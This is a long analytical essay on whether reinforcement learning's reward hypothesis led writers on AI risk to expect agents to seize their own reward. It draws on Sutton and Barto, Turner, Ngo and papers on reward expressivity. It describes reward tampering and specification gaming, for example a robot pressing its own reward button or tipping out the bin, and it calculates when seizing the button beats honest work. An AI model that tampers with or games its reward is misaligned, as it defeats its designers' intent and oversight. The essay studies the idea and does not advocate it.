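# Did reinforcement learning's reward hypothesis create the expectation that AI agents would seize their own reward?

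## What reward is, and five claims that are easily confused

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a number called the reward, and a learning procedure gradually shifts its behaviour toward actions that brought higher rewards. Researchers have used the method to teach robots to walk, to train programs that play board games and, in recent years, to improve the large language models behind chatbots.

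Many people who write about the risks of advanced AI have expected that a capable enough program would pursue reward for its own sake and would take control of whatever issues the reward, because that is the surest way to get it. One possible explanation is that this expectation came from reinforcement learning, whose textbooks describe agents that maximize reward. Testing this explanation takes some care, because "agents maximize reward" can stand for several different claims, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting the rest.

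### How a reinforcement learning system works

In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (2018) divide the world into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each step the agent receives a description of the current situation (the state) and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a single number, the reward signal. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. A policy can be a simple lookup table or involve a long search.

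The example used throughout is a robot that tidies an office while a supervisor watches. Whenever the robot puts a piece of trash in the bin, she presses a button that sends the robot's software a reward of 1. At every other step the reward is 0. The button sits on a desk and the robot has an arm, so it could also press the button itself.

A single reward is a poor measure of how the robot is doing, because an action can pay off much later. The quantity to maximize is therefore the return, the sum of rewards from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

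Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here R is the reward at each step and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot bins one item every ten steps, starting ten steps from now. The return is 0.9⁹ + 0.9¹⁹ + 0.9²⁹ and so on, or about 0.6. If the robot received a reward of 1 at every step, the return would be 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

Most of the methods in the textbook also estimate a value function, which gives the return the agent can expect from each state onward. A robot standing over the bin with a can in its gripper has earned nothing yet, but its state has a high value. Sutton and Barto show how a program can learn such values with noughts and crosses. The program keeps a table with an estimated chance of winning from every position. Won positions start at 1, lost or drawn ones at 0, and all others at 0.5. After a move, the program shifts the value of the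 earlier position a little toward the value of the later one:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[V(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

With α at 0.1, the estimated value of a position that led straight to a win rises from 0.5 to 0.55. Over many games, the credit for winning spreads backward to the moves that made the win possible, and the program chooses those moves more often.

Other methods adjust the policy directly instead of using a table of values. They make actions more probable if good returns followed them and less probable if bad returns did. Still other methods learn a model of the environment, which predicts the next state and reward, and use it to compare possible actions before taking any. A system that uses a model this way is called a planning agent.

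In all of this learning, reward shapes the policy during training. Engineers often stop the updates once the policy is good enough, then deploy it unchanged. The supervisor can go home with the button, and the robot will still bin trash the next morning. It no longer receives reward, so incoming reward can't be guiding it. The robot may have a learned prediction that full bins lead to button presses, or it may equally have just a set of routines that once led to presses, with nothing that refers to the button.

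### The five claims

With this vocabulary, the claims that people run together come apart as follows.

- (A) A reward signal defines the task.
- (B) Reward can express every goal.
- (C) Maximizing reward is enough for intelligence.
- (D) A trained agent will itself aim at reward.
- (E) A capable agent that aims at reward will seize the reward process.

Claim A is a convention for posing problems. The supervisor decides that trash in the bin is what counts and communicates this through the button. Claim B, Sutton's reward hypothesis, is about how much this convention can express. Claim C, the reward-is-enough hypothesis of 2021, is about the abilities a strong learner would develop in a rich environment. Claim D is about what the robot pursues once training has finished, which the first three leave open, and claim E is a consequence drawn from D. E is about reward seizure, which means taking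 control of the process that issues reward so that reward arrives without the intended task being done. Older writings call this wireheading, after experiments in which animals stimulated their own brains.

Inferring D from A assumes that training produces an agent that works for the reward itself. Suppose two robots were trained in the same office. One sees trash and follows a learned routine that ends at the bin. The other has learned that binning trash leads to button presses, and bins it to get them. As long as the supervisor presses the button for every item and for nothing else, the two robots behave the same way and receive the same reward, so you can't tell them apart from their reward record alone. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which uses a similar robot, distinguishes them by what they would prefer if reward and task were separated. A "reward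 optimizer" reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward.

The reward hypothesis, B, needs a different added premise to yield D, namely that the goal a policy ends up with matches the particular signal that trained it, even in cases where that signal and the task diverge. If B is true, then for every goal there is some reward signal whose maximization amounts to pursuing that goal. The robot that cares only about trash therefore maximizes a reward too, the number of items in the bin. But that number diverges from the signal the button sends as soon as somebody presses the button without cause. Without the added premise, B makes "the agent maximizes reward" close to empty, because it would be true of any agent with any goal, for some reward or other.

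As for C, a policy could develop perception, memory and foresight because they raise its score, whatever it uses them for. To conclude that the policy aims at reward, we also need the premise that no policy gets very good at earning reward in a rich environment unless it aims at reward.

Getting from D to E requires several more assumptions. The robot must be able to reach the button, and it must either know what the button does or press it by accident. It must also count its own presses as reward in the full sense. It could instead judge every plan by the supervisor's present standard, under which pressing the button has no value because it bins no trash. Seizing the button must also be worth more than honest work. In the figures above, honest work is worth 0.6 and an uninterrupted stream of presses is worth 10. If the supervisor catches the robot with probability p and switches it off for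 good, the attempt is worth 10(1 − p), ignoring the trip across the room. That is more than honest work for any p below about 94 percent. Finally, the robot must look far enough ahead. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts, so a robot holding a can over the bin gains nothing by setting off for the desk.

Some misbehaviour that resembles E requires neither D nor E. For example, a robot might tip the bin out and refill it, earning another button press for each item, without ever going near the button. This is specification gaming, which means getting a high score through an unintended solution without interfering with the reward process. Training can produce this behaviour simply because tipping the bin happened to come before some rewards. Reward tampering, by contrast, means altering the reward function, its inputs or its stored values.

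### Two things that "the agent" can mean

Much of the confusion comes from the word "agent". In 2022 the AI researcher Richard Ngo, replying to Turner's essay, proposed asking separately what the learning algorithm optimizes and what the learned policy optimizes. He preferred not to ask what the "RL agent" optimizes, because the phrase could refer to either.

In the office example, the algorithm is the procedure that takes in the record of states, actions and button presses and adjusts the robot's software to increase the return. It optimizes return more or less by construction, though no algorithm is sure to find the best policy. The policy is the result of those adjustments, and it might pursue trash in bins, button presses, some mixture, or nothing coherent enough to call a goal. "The agent maximizes reward" is a fair description of the algorithm, but as a statement about the policy it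 is claim D. Ngo compared the case to evolution, where a biologist can rightly say that natural selection favours genetic fitness even though humans mostly pursue other things. He also predicted that reinforcement learning researchers would mostly give sensible answers if asked about the algorithm and the policy separately. That was a guess and not a survey result, but if it is right, specialists used the phrase as shorthand, and the confusion began with readers who didn't know what it stood for.

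Sutton and Barto give a related warning on the second page of their first chapter. They point out that "reinforcement learning" names a problem, a class of methods for solving it and the field that studies both, and they trace many confusions to a failure to distinguish the problem from the methods. Ngo instead distinguishes a method from what it produces.

It is easy, and still common, to move from a claim about the algorithm to a claim about the policy it trains. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on training language models, describes a model that faces problems it can't yet solve. The model earns one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the answer in a box. The format reward climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero. The book first says that reinforcement learning maximizes reward, then in the next sentence calls the format reward "the one the model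 will chase". The model may chase it in the sense that it has some representation of how graders award points. Or perhaps boxed answers were the only outputs that ever earned anything, so the algorithm made them more frequent, and the model represents nothing about points. The reward and accuracy curves would look the same in both cases. The difference hardly matters for the book's purpose, which is to get developers to reward what they really want, but claim D depends entirely on it.

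Ngo's two targets are sometimes the same, however. Engineers can build a planning agent that predicts the reward each possible action would bring and then takes the action with the highest total. Such an agent pursues predicted reward because it was programmed to, so we don't need a theory of what training produces to explain why. D is true of this agent by design, at least to the extent that its predictions are accurate. Whether it was reasonable to expect reward seizure thus depends partly on which kind of system people had in mind.

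### The origin claim and its rivals

The claim under test is that D and E entered the debate about AI risk because reinforcement learning textbooks taught A, B and C in words that sounded like D. This is a historical claim, and it requires three things to be true: the textbooks used such words, writers on AI risk got the idea from them, directly or at second hand, and the wording persuaded those writers, rather than a separate argument for D. A quotation from a textbook is evidence only for the first.

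One rival answer is that writers on AI risk reached E on their own. A person can get to E in a few steps, without reading about reinforcement learning, by assuming that a capable machine will pursue some goal and asking what happens if that goal is a high score.

Psychology is another possible source, one that both communities could have drawn on. The word "reward" comes from the study of animal learning, and the image of the animal that stimulates its own brain comes from laboratory experiments. Sutton and Barto acknowledge this influence. In the preface to their first edition, they recall that in late 1979 they were working on the ideas of A. Harry Klopf and were struck by the simple notion of a learning system "that wants something", or a "hedonistic" one. They also liken reward to pleasure and pain. This evidence shows that the picture of a reward-loving learner is older than their textbook,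 but also that the textbook passed it on.

The remaining rival explanation is that D came from mathematical theory. Theorists have defined ideal agents that choose whatever maximizes expected reward, and D is true of these agents by definition. A commenter on Turner's later essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) gave the example of AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run but that "definitely does maximise reward". The commenter added that Monte Carlo tree search, the look-ahead method in game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, also maximizes reward directly. Turner agreed about AIXI in theory but did not accept it as an example of a system that anyone has produced. If writers on AI risk reasoned from ideal agents of this kind, they could have reached D without misreading a textbook. Their mistake, if they made one, was to apply a theorem about ideal agents to trained ones.

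These answers can all be partly true, since one author may have read Sutton and Barto, the rat experiments and the theory of ideal agents in the same year. We can separate them by checking who cited whom and, above all, what reason each writer gave for the step to D.

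## Reward as the definition of a task in Sutton and Barto's textbook

The origin claim depends on a textbook having described agents as pursuing reward, and Sutton and Barto's did. In the 1998 edition, they wrote that a reinforcement learning agent's "sole objective" is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, and they kept the sentence almost unchanged in 2018. The surrounding text makes it harder to maintain claim D, that a trained agent will itself aim at reward, though a reader who remembered only this sentence would come away believing it.

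### Goal and training signal in one paragraph

The sentence comes from a paragraph in the first chapter that introduces the reward signal. In the 2018 version, Sutton and Barto first say that the signal defines the goal of a reinforcement learning problem. They then state the agent's sole objective and compare reward with pleasure and pain. After that, they turn to how reward changes the policy, calling it "the primary basis for altering the policy". If low reward follows an action, the learning procedure may change the policy so that the agent picks a different action next time.

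Within a few lines, the textbook uses reward both as the standard for judging behaviour and as the signal that changes it. These uses can be separated. The supervisor in the office could count binned items to score a hand-programmed robot that never learns. She could also train a robot on one number, such as a small reward for each step toward the bin, and judge it by another. Jonathan Sorg, a reinforcement learning researcher, later made a similar distinction between reward that defines the task and reward that guides the agent so that it learns the task efficiently. We can't infer from either use what the robot aims for once it has learned.

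Sutton and Barto later put more emphasis on reward's role in training. In 1998 they wrote only that reward "may" serve as a basis for altering the policy, but in the later edition they called it the "primary basis".

Sutton and Barto's definition of the field also suggests that "objective" describes the problem rather than a state of the agent. They define reinforcement learning by a kind of problem and count any method well suited to solving it as a reinforcement learning method. They mention genetic algorithms as one approach, which run many fixed policies, keep the ones that collected the most reward, add random variations of them and repeat. (They consider these methods less efficient in many cases and leave them out of the book.) A fixed policy never learns from reward and need not even receive it. Total reward still measures its success, so in this sense it has the same objective as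 any agent in the book.

### Reward as an instruction from the designer

In their third chapter, Sutton and Barto advise people who choose rewards that the reward signal is a way of telling the robot "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". For a robot learning to walk, researchers have made the reward proportional to its forward motion. For a chess program, the natural rewards are 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw or an unfinished game. Sutton and Barto assert without reservation that a reward signal defines the task, which is claim A. In 2018 they added the reward hypothesis to this section, which did not include it in 1998.

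Sutton and Barto also warned in 1998 that the instruction can go wrong through specification gaming. If a designer rewards a chess program for capturing pieces, the program might find a way to capture them even at the cost of losing the game. In one of their examples, a robot earns a reward for each soda can it collects, and they closed a small loophole by adding that somebody should confirm the can is empty.

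Sutton and Barto make the same point with a maze exercise in both editions. A robot gets 1 for escaping and 0 at every other step, with no discounting, and after much training it shows no improvement. They ask the student what is wrong and whether the designer has communicated what the agent should achieve. Every escape earns a total of 1, whether it takes twenty steps or two thousand, so nothing in the reward favours leaving sooner. With a reward of −1 per step, the short escape would score −20 and the long one −2,000. In all of these cases the fault lies in the designer's instruction, and the reader can identify it without considering what the robot wants.

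One sentence in the same passage, however, suggests that the agent and its designers have separate goals. Designers must provide rewards in such a way that "in maximizing them the agent will also achieve our goals". The word "also" suggests that the agent works for reward, and that people get the result they want because they have made the reward depend on it. We might describe an employee who cares only about wages in the same way, and such an employee would be a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. But the advice doesn't depend on the agent wanting reward. A designer should avoid rewarding the program for capturing pieces whether it ends up wanting points, pieces or nothing at all.

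Mathewson (2024) observes in *The Reward Problem* that most research in the field assumes a meaningful reward signal at every moment, and that this signal usually comes from a function a person programmed to turn the agent's observations and actions into numbers. He doubts that reinforcement learning can work in the real world if someone must write such a function before an agent enters each new environment. What the textbook calls the agent's goal is, by his description, typically a few lines of code that someone else wrote, and the trained policy may never have had access to that code.

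### The boundary between agent and environment

In the formal framework, the designer drops out and reward arrives from the environment. The 2018 edition describes an environment by a single function:

p(s′, r | s, a) = Pr{Sₜ = s′, Rₜ = r | Sₜ₋₁ = s, Aₜ₋₁ = a}

The function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability that the next state will be s′ and the reward r if the agent takes action a in state s. It covers both the next state and the reward, so the reward is treated as something the environment produces.

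Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent can't change arbitrarily as part of its environment. This usually includes a robot's motors, joints and sensors, and an animal's muscles and skeleton. In the office example, the agent is only the software that picks actions, and the arm, camera and button belong to the environment. Sutton and Barto also place the computation of reward in the environment, even if it happens on a chip inside the robot, because this computation defines the agent's task and "thus must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily".

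Sutton and Barto put the point more strongly in 1998, writing in the first chapter that the reward function "must necessarily be unalterable by the agent". In the third chapter, they explained to newcomers surprised to find reward outside the agent that an ultimate goal should be something over which the agent has imperfect control. The agent should not be able to "simply decree" that it has received a reward. The lecture slides based on the book condense this into a rule that a goal must lie outside the agent's direct control and therefore outside the agent. If a robot could set its reward to 1 as freely as it moves its arm, it would get a perfect score in every task without doing anything and have nothing to learn. The 2018 edition omits the word "unalterable" and the explanation for newcomers, but keeps the requirement in its discussion of the boundary between agent and environment.

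So Sutton and Barto had considered an agent that awards itself reward, at least as a case to rule out. But they ruled it out as a condition on a well-posed problem, which does not physically prevent a real agent from doing it. A reward process normally includes a program that computes the reward, sensors that feed the program and perhaps a channel through which people can update it. All of these exist in hardware that a capable machine might reach. Sutton and Barto add that the boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's "absolute control, not of its knowledge", so an agent in their framework may know everything about how its rewards come about, including how to seize them, but is assumed to lack the control to do so.

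However, an agent that can't change its reward "arbitrarily" may still be able to control it. The office robot can't make a reward arrive by willing it, but it can cross the room and press the button. Formally, this is an ordinary action: if the robot is at the desk and presses, the reward is 1 with probability 1. The robot hasn't altered the rule that links presses to reward. With γ at 0.9 and nobody to stop it, the policy with the highest return is to go to the desk and keep pressing. Under the framework, that policy is the best solution to the task, because the reward signal defines the task. We can call it seizure only by referring to what the supervisor meant, which no term in the formula represents.

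The kind of learning rule the textbook teaches could even lead the robot to the button by accident. When rewards can arrive at any step, the update from noughts and crosses becomes:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

Suppose the state "arm on the button" starts with a value of 0. The robot's arm comes to rest there by accident, and the robot receives a reward of 1 at every step. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the value of that state rises to 0.1 after one step, about 0.2 after two and about 0.68 after seven, on its way to 10. The start of a round of honest tidying is still worth about 0.6, so after seven steps the button state has the higher value, and a robot that heads for high-valued states will tend to keep its arm on the button. This can happen without any plan to take over, as long as the robot comes across the button while it is still learning.

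The textbook's own cleaning robot could not do this. Its decision-making agent sees only whether the battery is high or low. It chooses between searching for cans, waiting for someone to bring one and, when the battery is low, going back to recharge. It earns 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs out and it has to wait for rescue. None of its actions lets it tamper with the count of cans, so it can't learn to interfere with its reward. Claim E arises as a question only for agents with a much wider range of actions.

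### Rewards made inside the body

Some researchers, including Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language, think that reward doesn't belong in the environment at all. The objection has some intuitive force, since an office contains trash and bins but no rewards until somebody decides what to reward. A common reply is that agents can also have intrinsic rewards, often defined as the surprise in what they sense or the error in their own predictions. *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?*, a 2025 essay that discusses the objection, rejects this reply as a patch that fails to explain human curiosity.

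Sutton and Barto had anticipated part of the complaint in 1998. They granted that animals recognize most of their ultimate goals through computations inside their own bodies, for example with sensors for food, hunger, pain and pleasure. They responded by defining the learning agent's boundary so that these parts of the body fall outside it. Likewise, if a robot's goal concerns its own energy reserves, the reserves count as part of the environment. They also allowed an agent to define internal rewards for itself, and noted that many methods do this.

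Barto later developed the idea in work on intrinsic motivation, the psychologists' term for doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. He described a common perception that reinforcement learning can handle only extrinsic motivation, in which somebody supplies the reward from outside, and set out to frame intrinsic motivation in the same theory. Counting most of the organism as "environment" makes this easier, because an animal's reward can then come from its own brain and still reach the learning agent from outside.

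This reply answers the objection that reward has no place in the outside world, but it leaves open whether a single number, given to the learner ready-made, describes well how people come to value things. It also makes the control requirement seem more fragile. If the reward circuit is inside a robot's casing, only the line in the diagram puts it out of the robot's reach, since the robot is physically closer to the circuit than to any piece of trash.

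### Where the talk of pleasure came from

The language of pleasure and pain is older than the textbook, and its sources differ on what reward does. In a 1948 report, Alan Turing described a machine with a "pleasure-pain system". When the machine has no settled action for a situation, it picks one at random and notes it tentatively. A pain stimulus cancels all the tentative notes, and a pleasure stimulus makes them permanent. Pleasure here is only a training signal, and nothing in the design makes the machine seek it.

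The psychologist Edward Thorndike had described animals in a similar way in 1911. In his Law of Effect, which Sutton and Barto quote at length, responses closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, so the animal is more likely to repeat them. The law describes how satisfaction strengthens a habit, but not whether the animal acts in order to be satisfied.

Sutton and Barto's history also includes a machine that learned from reward, though it would be odd to say that it wanted reward. In the early 1960s, Donald Michie described MENACE, a noughts and crosses player made of matchboxes. Each box stood for one position and held coloured beads, with a colour for each possible move. The operator chose the machine's move by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position. After the game, the operator added beads to the boxes used as a reward, or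 removed them as a punishment. The machine improved with play.

The learning system that "wants something" in Sutton and Barto's preface comes from Harry Klopf, to whose memory they dedicated the 1998 edition. He thought researchers had come to focus almost exclusively on supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies the right answers, and had lost sight of what Sutton and Barto call the "hedonic aspects of behavior". He applied the idea even to single cells, with a "hedonistic neuron" that treats every excitatory input as a reward and every inhibitory input as a punishment. His view comes closer to D than anything in Turing or Thorndike. But Sutton and Barto describe what he thought was missing as a drive to get some result from the environment and to steer it toward desired ends. That could apply to a robot that wants full bins just as well as to one that wants button presses.

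Sutton and Barto weakened their comparison of reward to pleasure between editions. In 1998 they wrote that in a biological system it "would not be inappropriate to identify rewards with pleasure and ...", but in 2018 they only called rewards analogous to these experiences.

The language of maximizing came from a separate tradition, optimal control. In the 1950s, engineers in that field looked for ways to design a controller that minimizes some measure of a system's behaviour over time, and Richard Bellman's methods for solving such problems became part of reinforcement learning. The measure plainly belongs to the engineer. A controller in an oil refinery may optimize the balance of yield, cost and quality, but nobody thinks it cares about the result. In a footnote to the 2018 edition, Sutton and Barto say they write "agent" where engineers would write "controller" because the word means more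 to a wider audience. "Agent" probably also implies more than they needed. "The controller's sole objective is to maximize total reward" is mathematically equivalent to the same sentence with "agent", but it is much less likely to make a reader think of a machine that plans to seize its own reward.

### Whether the textbook asserts claim D

Some of Sutton and Barto's wording cannot be explained as shorthand. In both editions they write that the agent "always learns to maximize its reward". While revising the book for its second edition, they went further and described a reinforcement learning agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives", even when it never reaches the maximum. They were addressing a different concern, that readers might take optimizing a quantity to mean achieving its best possible value. The sentence does not appear in the corresponding section of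 the published edition, but it is hard to read as a remark about the problem alone.

Other passages count against D. Sutton and Barto state that all reinforcement learning agents have explicit goals. In their examples, "explicit" means that the agent can judge its progress from what it senses directly, so the statement need not be a claim about motives. A chess player knows whether he has won, and a refinery controller can sense how much petroleum is coming out. The goals in these examples are wins, petroleum, a charged battery and a man's breakfast, not reward.

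The best support for D is that most methods in the book choose actions by estimated value, so the agent contains some representation of future reward. How strongly this supports D depends on the method. A robot with a table of values, trained only on trash, would head for the bin even with an unguarded button in plain view, because its table has no record of the reward from pressing the button. A planning agent whose model covered the button would go to the desk to press it, since D is true of that agent by design. For the robot with the table, D holds only in situations where the table has learned to predict reward. Methods that adjust the policy directly don't need such predictions, and for them the definition of the task doesn't settle whether D is true.

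The framework makes it easy to miss the difference between earning reward and pursuing it. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticize the field's tendency to model environments and neglect agents, which they call the environment spotlight. Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook shows this tendency. In it, a complete specification of an environment defines a task, while the agent is whatever learns and makes the decisions. Abel and colleagues also object to treating learning as the search for a solution to a task, when it could be seen as continual adaptation. If a trained policy counts as the solution, and the solution is defined as the policy with the highest return, then "the agent maximizes reward" is true by definition. This definition does not distinguish a policy that pursues reward from one that earned high reward in training because it had come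 to pursue something else.

As for the origin claim, the textbook did use words that sound like D, and the 1998 edition, the only one published before 2018, used the stronger wording about pleasure. But in the chapters that set up the framework, Sutton and Barto don't ask what a trained robot would do if its reward no longer matched the trash it collected. A writer who concluded D about trained agents in general could have quoted many sentences from those chapters, but would have had to find the reason for D elsewhere.

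## The reward hypothesis as a claim about which goals can be written as reward

One sentence in the 2018 edition of the textbook looks like a reason for D. It states the reward hypothesis, claim B, which Sutton and Barto added to their discussion of goals. They propose that everything people call "goals and purposes" can be "well thought of" as maximizing "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where the signal is reward. If every goal is ultimately a goal of maximizing reward, then any trained robot that has a goal would seem to aim at reward. Whether that follows depends on how we read the sentence.

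The sentence is older than the 2018 edition. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) traces it to a page Sutton put on his website in 2004 and to a 2017 lecture by Michael Littman, another reinforcement learning researcher. Sutton and Barto credit Littman with suggesting the hypothesis, and Abel and colleagues call it "Sutton and Littman's reward hypothesis" in a summary of their paper. A writer on AI risk could therefore have come across it from 2004 onward, but not in the textbook until 2018. Littman also co-wrote the 2021 paper, which presents tasks that no reward of the usual kind can express.

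### What the sentence claims

The phrase "goals and purposes" covers any goal that people, animals or machines might have, and nothing in the sentence refers to training. It applies as much to a chess player who has never heard of reinforcement learning as to a robot that learned from button presses. So the claim is only that reward maximization describes these goals well, not that they come from a reward signal.

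The phrase "well thought of" also suggests that the hypothesis is about how goals can be described. In a 2016 post on the definition of intelligence, which Matuschak summarizes in *Rich Sutton*, Sutton asked whether a thermostat is trying to achieve a goal. He adopted the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answer that we should think of a system as having a goal when doing so is a useful way to understand its behaviour. By this standard, we could call the office robot a reward maximizer because the description predicts where it will go next, even if we found nothing in its software that represents reward. Sutton wrote the post twelve years after the hypothesis, so it is only indirect evidence of what he had meant.

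"Scalar" means the signal is a single number, and "expected value of the cumulative sum" means only the average total matters. These two phrases contain most of the hypothesis's mathematical content, because they exclude goals that don't fit on one scale and goals that depend on more than the average total.

"Received" comes closest to D, because what an agent receives arrives through a channel, and an agent whose purpose was to receive as much as possible would have a reason to take over the channel. But the sentence would be false if it meant that every purpose is of this kind. A woman who writes a will wants her children to have the house, and she doesn't expect to receive any signal when they get it. A more modest reading is that, for every goal, some signal would be higher on average for behaviour that serves the goal better. Somebody could score wills by who ends up with the house,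 and the scores would match the woman's wishes even if she never saw the scores.

Researchers who have tried to make the hypothesis precise have taken the modest reading. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob. They separate what Alice's task is from which signal would convey it to Bob, and they suggest treating reward as a means of conveying a task. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) take "received" to cover both rewards that the agent can compute from its own observations and rewards that an outside observer supplies. In both cases, the goal is a set of preferences that exists before anyone chooses a reward. They also note that if the hypothesis holds, a system able to achieve every goal might have to maximize reward "at least implicitly", which leaves room for a system that has no notion of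 reward.

These papers still use shorthand that sounds like D. Abel and colleagues open by calling reward "the driving force for reinforcement-learning agents", and they cast Bob as a standard reward-maximizing agent. They treat this as a simplification and state that they ignore reward's role in shaping the learning process. They therefore study which policies would score highest under a given reward, not what Bob would come to want.

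### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in 2022, set out to find the exact conditions under which the hypothesis is true, rather than to confirm or refute it. They start from histories, which are records of what the agent observed and did at each step, such as everything the office robot's camera showed and every movement it made in a day. Because chance affects which history occurs, they define a goal as a preference between gambles over histories. One policy is better than another if, from some step onward, the gamble it produces is always preferred. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that for every such goal, some choice of reward and discount at each step ranks all policies in the same order as the goal does.

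This is true if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a chance of A and otherwise C is better than the same chance of B and otherwise C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
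- Temporal γ-indifference: if we put the same step in front of two histories, the strength of the preference between them changes by a factor that depends only on that step.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee a utility function u, which gives each whole history a number so that better gambles have higher average utility. These four are enough to make the hypothesis true if reward may depend on the entire past. We can define each step's reward as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far, and these increases add up to the total. But whoever computes the reward then has to remember everything that has happened.

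Temporal γ-indifference removes the need for this memory. Write t·h for the history that begins with step t and continues with h, and give the empty history a utility of 0. Now compare h with the empty history. The difference in utility between them is u(h). If step t comes first in both, the difference is u(t·h) − u(t), and the axiom makes this equal to γ(t)u(h). If we call u(t) the reward for step t, we get

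u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The utility of a history is thus the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Applying the equation repeatedly gives the return from the textbook, except that the discount may differ from step to step.

Each axiom excludes some goals that people might have. Completeness fails for anybody who finds two options incomparable. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues mention happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and a breakfast, as pairs that may have no common measure. A reward function still gives each option a number, so it has to rank one above the other or treat them as equal. Transitivity fails when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no assignment of numbers can represent those preferences.

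Independence fails for goals with a limit attached, as an example with numbers from Bowling and colleagues shows. Suppose the supervisor wants the robot to work fast, provided that its average safety score does not fall below 0. A rushed day scores 1 for speed and −1 for safety, and a careful day scores 0 for speed and 1 for safety. She prefers a coin flip between the two kinds of day, with an average safety of 0, to a certain rushed day, because the rushed day breaks her limit. Now suppose that each option has a one-in-two chance of being replaced by a careful day. The coin flip then carries a one-in-four chance of a rushed day, and the formerly certain rushed day has a one-in-two chance. The second option now meets her limit and is faster, so her preference reverses.

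The same limit violates continuity. The coin flip is better than a guaranteed careful day, and a guaranteed rushed day is worst. But adding even a tiny chance of the guaranteed rushed day to the coin flip lowers average safety below 0. The mixture changes from the best option to a forbidden one without ever being exactly as good as the careful day.

Temporal γ-indifference can fail when someone dislikes risk. Suppose a fair coin gives a robot 0 points or 1, and the robot may then add 1 more. Its owner scores its behavior by the average total minus three times the variance. If the robot adds a point only when the coin gave it none, the total is always 1 and the score is 1. If it always adds a point, the average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the score is 0.75. The right choice depends on how the coin fell, which a reward that ignores the past can't express. Bowling and colleagues point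 out that the designer can fix this case by including the coin's result in the state.

An obvious objection is that people often break these axioms, as psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found. Bowling and colleagues reply that how we express a goal is distinct from how we behave in pursuing it. This reply protects the hypothesis but makes it a claim about goals that somebody could state rationally, and we can learn little from it about what goes on inside any actual agent.

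### A task that no ordinary reward can express

The clearest counterexample in the 2021 paper has only two states and two actions. In an office version, a robot alternates between the kitchen and the hall whatever it does, and in each room it puts the trash in either a blue or a black bag. The supervisor wants to be able to tell the two rooms' trash apart, so she accepts only a policy that uses blue in the kitchen and black in the hall, or the reverse.

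She may choose any reward that depends on the current room and bag, which is what researchers call a Markov reward. Let V(x, y) be the return of the policy that uses colour x in the kitchen and y in the hall. If the robot starts in the kitchen, then

V(x, y) = [r(kitchen, x) + γ r(hall, y)] / (1 − γ²)

The kitchen bag and the hall bag contribute separately. It follows that

V(blue, black) + V(black, blue) = V(blue, blue) + V(black, black)

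because each of the four possible rewards appears once on either side. Suppose both acceptable policies are optimal, with return M. The left side is then 2M, so the right side is too. Neither policy on the right can have a return above M, because M is the highest there is, so both must have a return of exactly M. The two policies that use the same colour everywhere are therefore also optimal, and the supervisor has failed to exclude them.

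Suppose she gives a reward of 1 for blue in the kitchen and 1 for black in the hall. That combination then has the highest return, but the reverse combination has the lowest. To raise the return of the reverse combination, she must reward black in the kitchen or blue in the hall, and either reward also raises the return of a policy that uses one colour throughout. Letting the acceptable policies have different returns, as long as each beats both unacceptable ones, doesn't help either, because the left side of the equation would then have to be larger than the right.

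Abel and colleagues find that no Markov reward can express their two-state task, whatever the discount rate and however actions move the agent between the states. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) explains why in general terms. A Markov reward determines a set of best actions in each state, and any policy that chooses only from these sets is optimal. The supervisor's task can't be expressed this way because it requires the choice in one room to depend on the choice in the other. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

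Such cases also arise outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and nearly always found that rewards could express only some of the sets. The share of sets that rewards could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient procedure that takes a finite environment and a task, and either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

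How much this weakens the hypothesis depends on what the reward can take into account. If the robot's state includes the colour of the last bag, the supervisor can express the task by giving a reward of 1 whenever the robot switches colour. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists other ways to rank the four policies correctly, including reward machines, which adjust the reward according to past events. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to temporal γ-indifference, an axiom under which a shared first step may weaken a preference but may not reverse it. The robot's task violates this axiom because black in the hall is better than blue after a blue bag in the kitchen, but worse after a black one. So the hypothesis is false if reward can depend only on the current state and action and the designer must take the states as given,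 but Sutton's sentence includes neither restriction.

### An assumption that the field has begun to question

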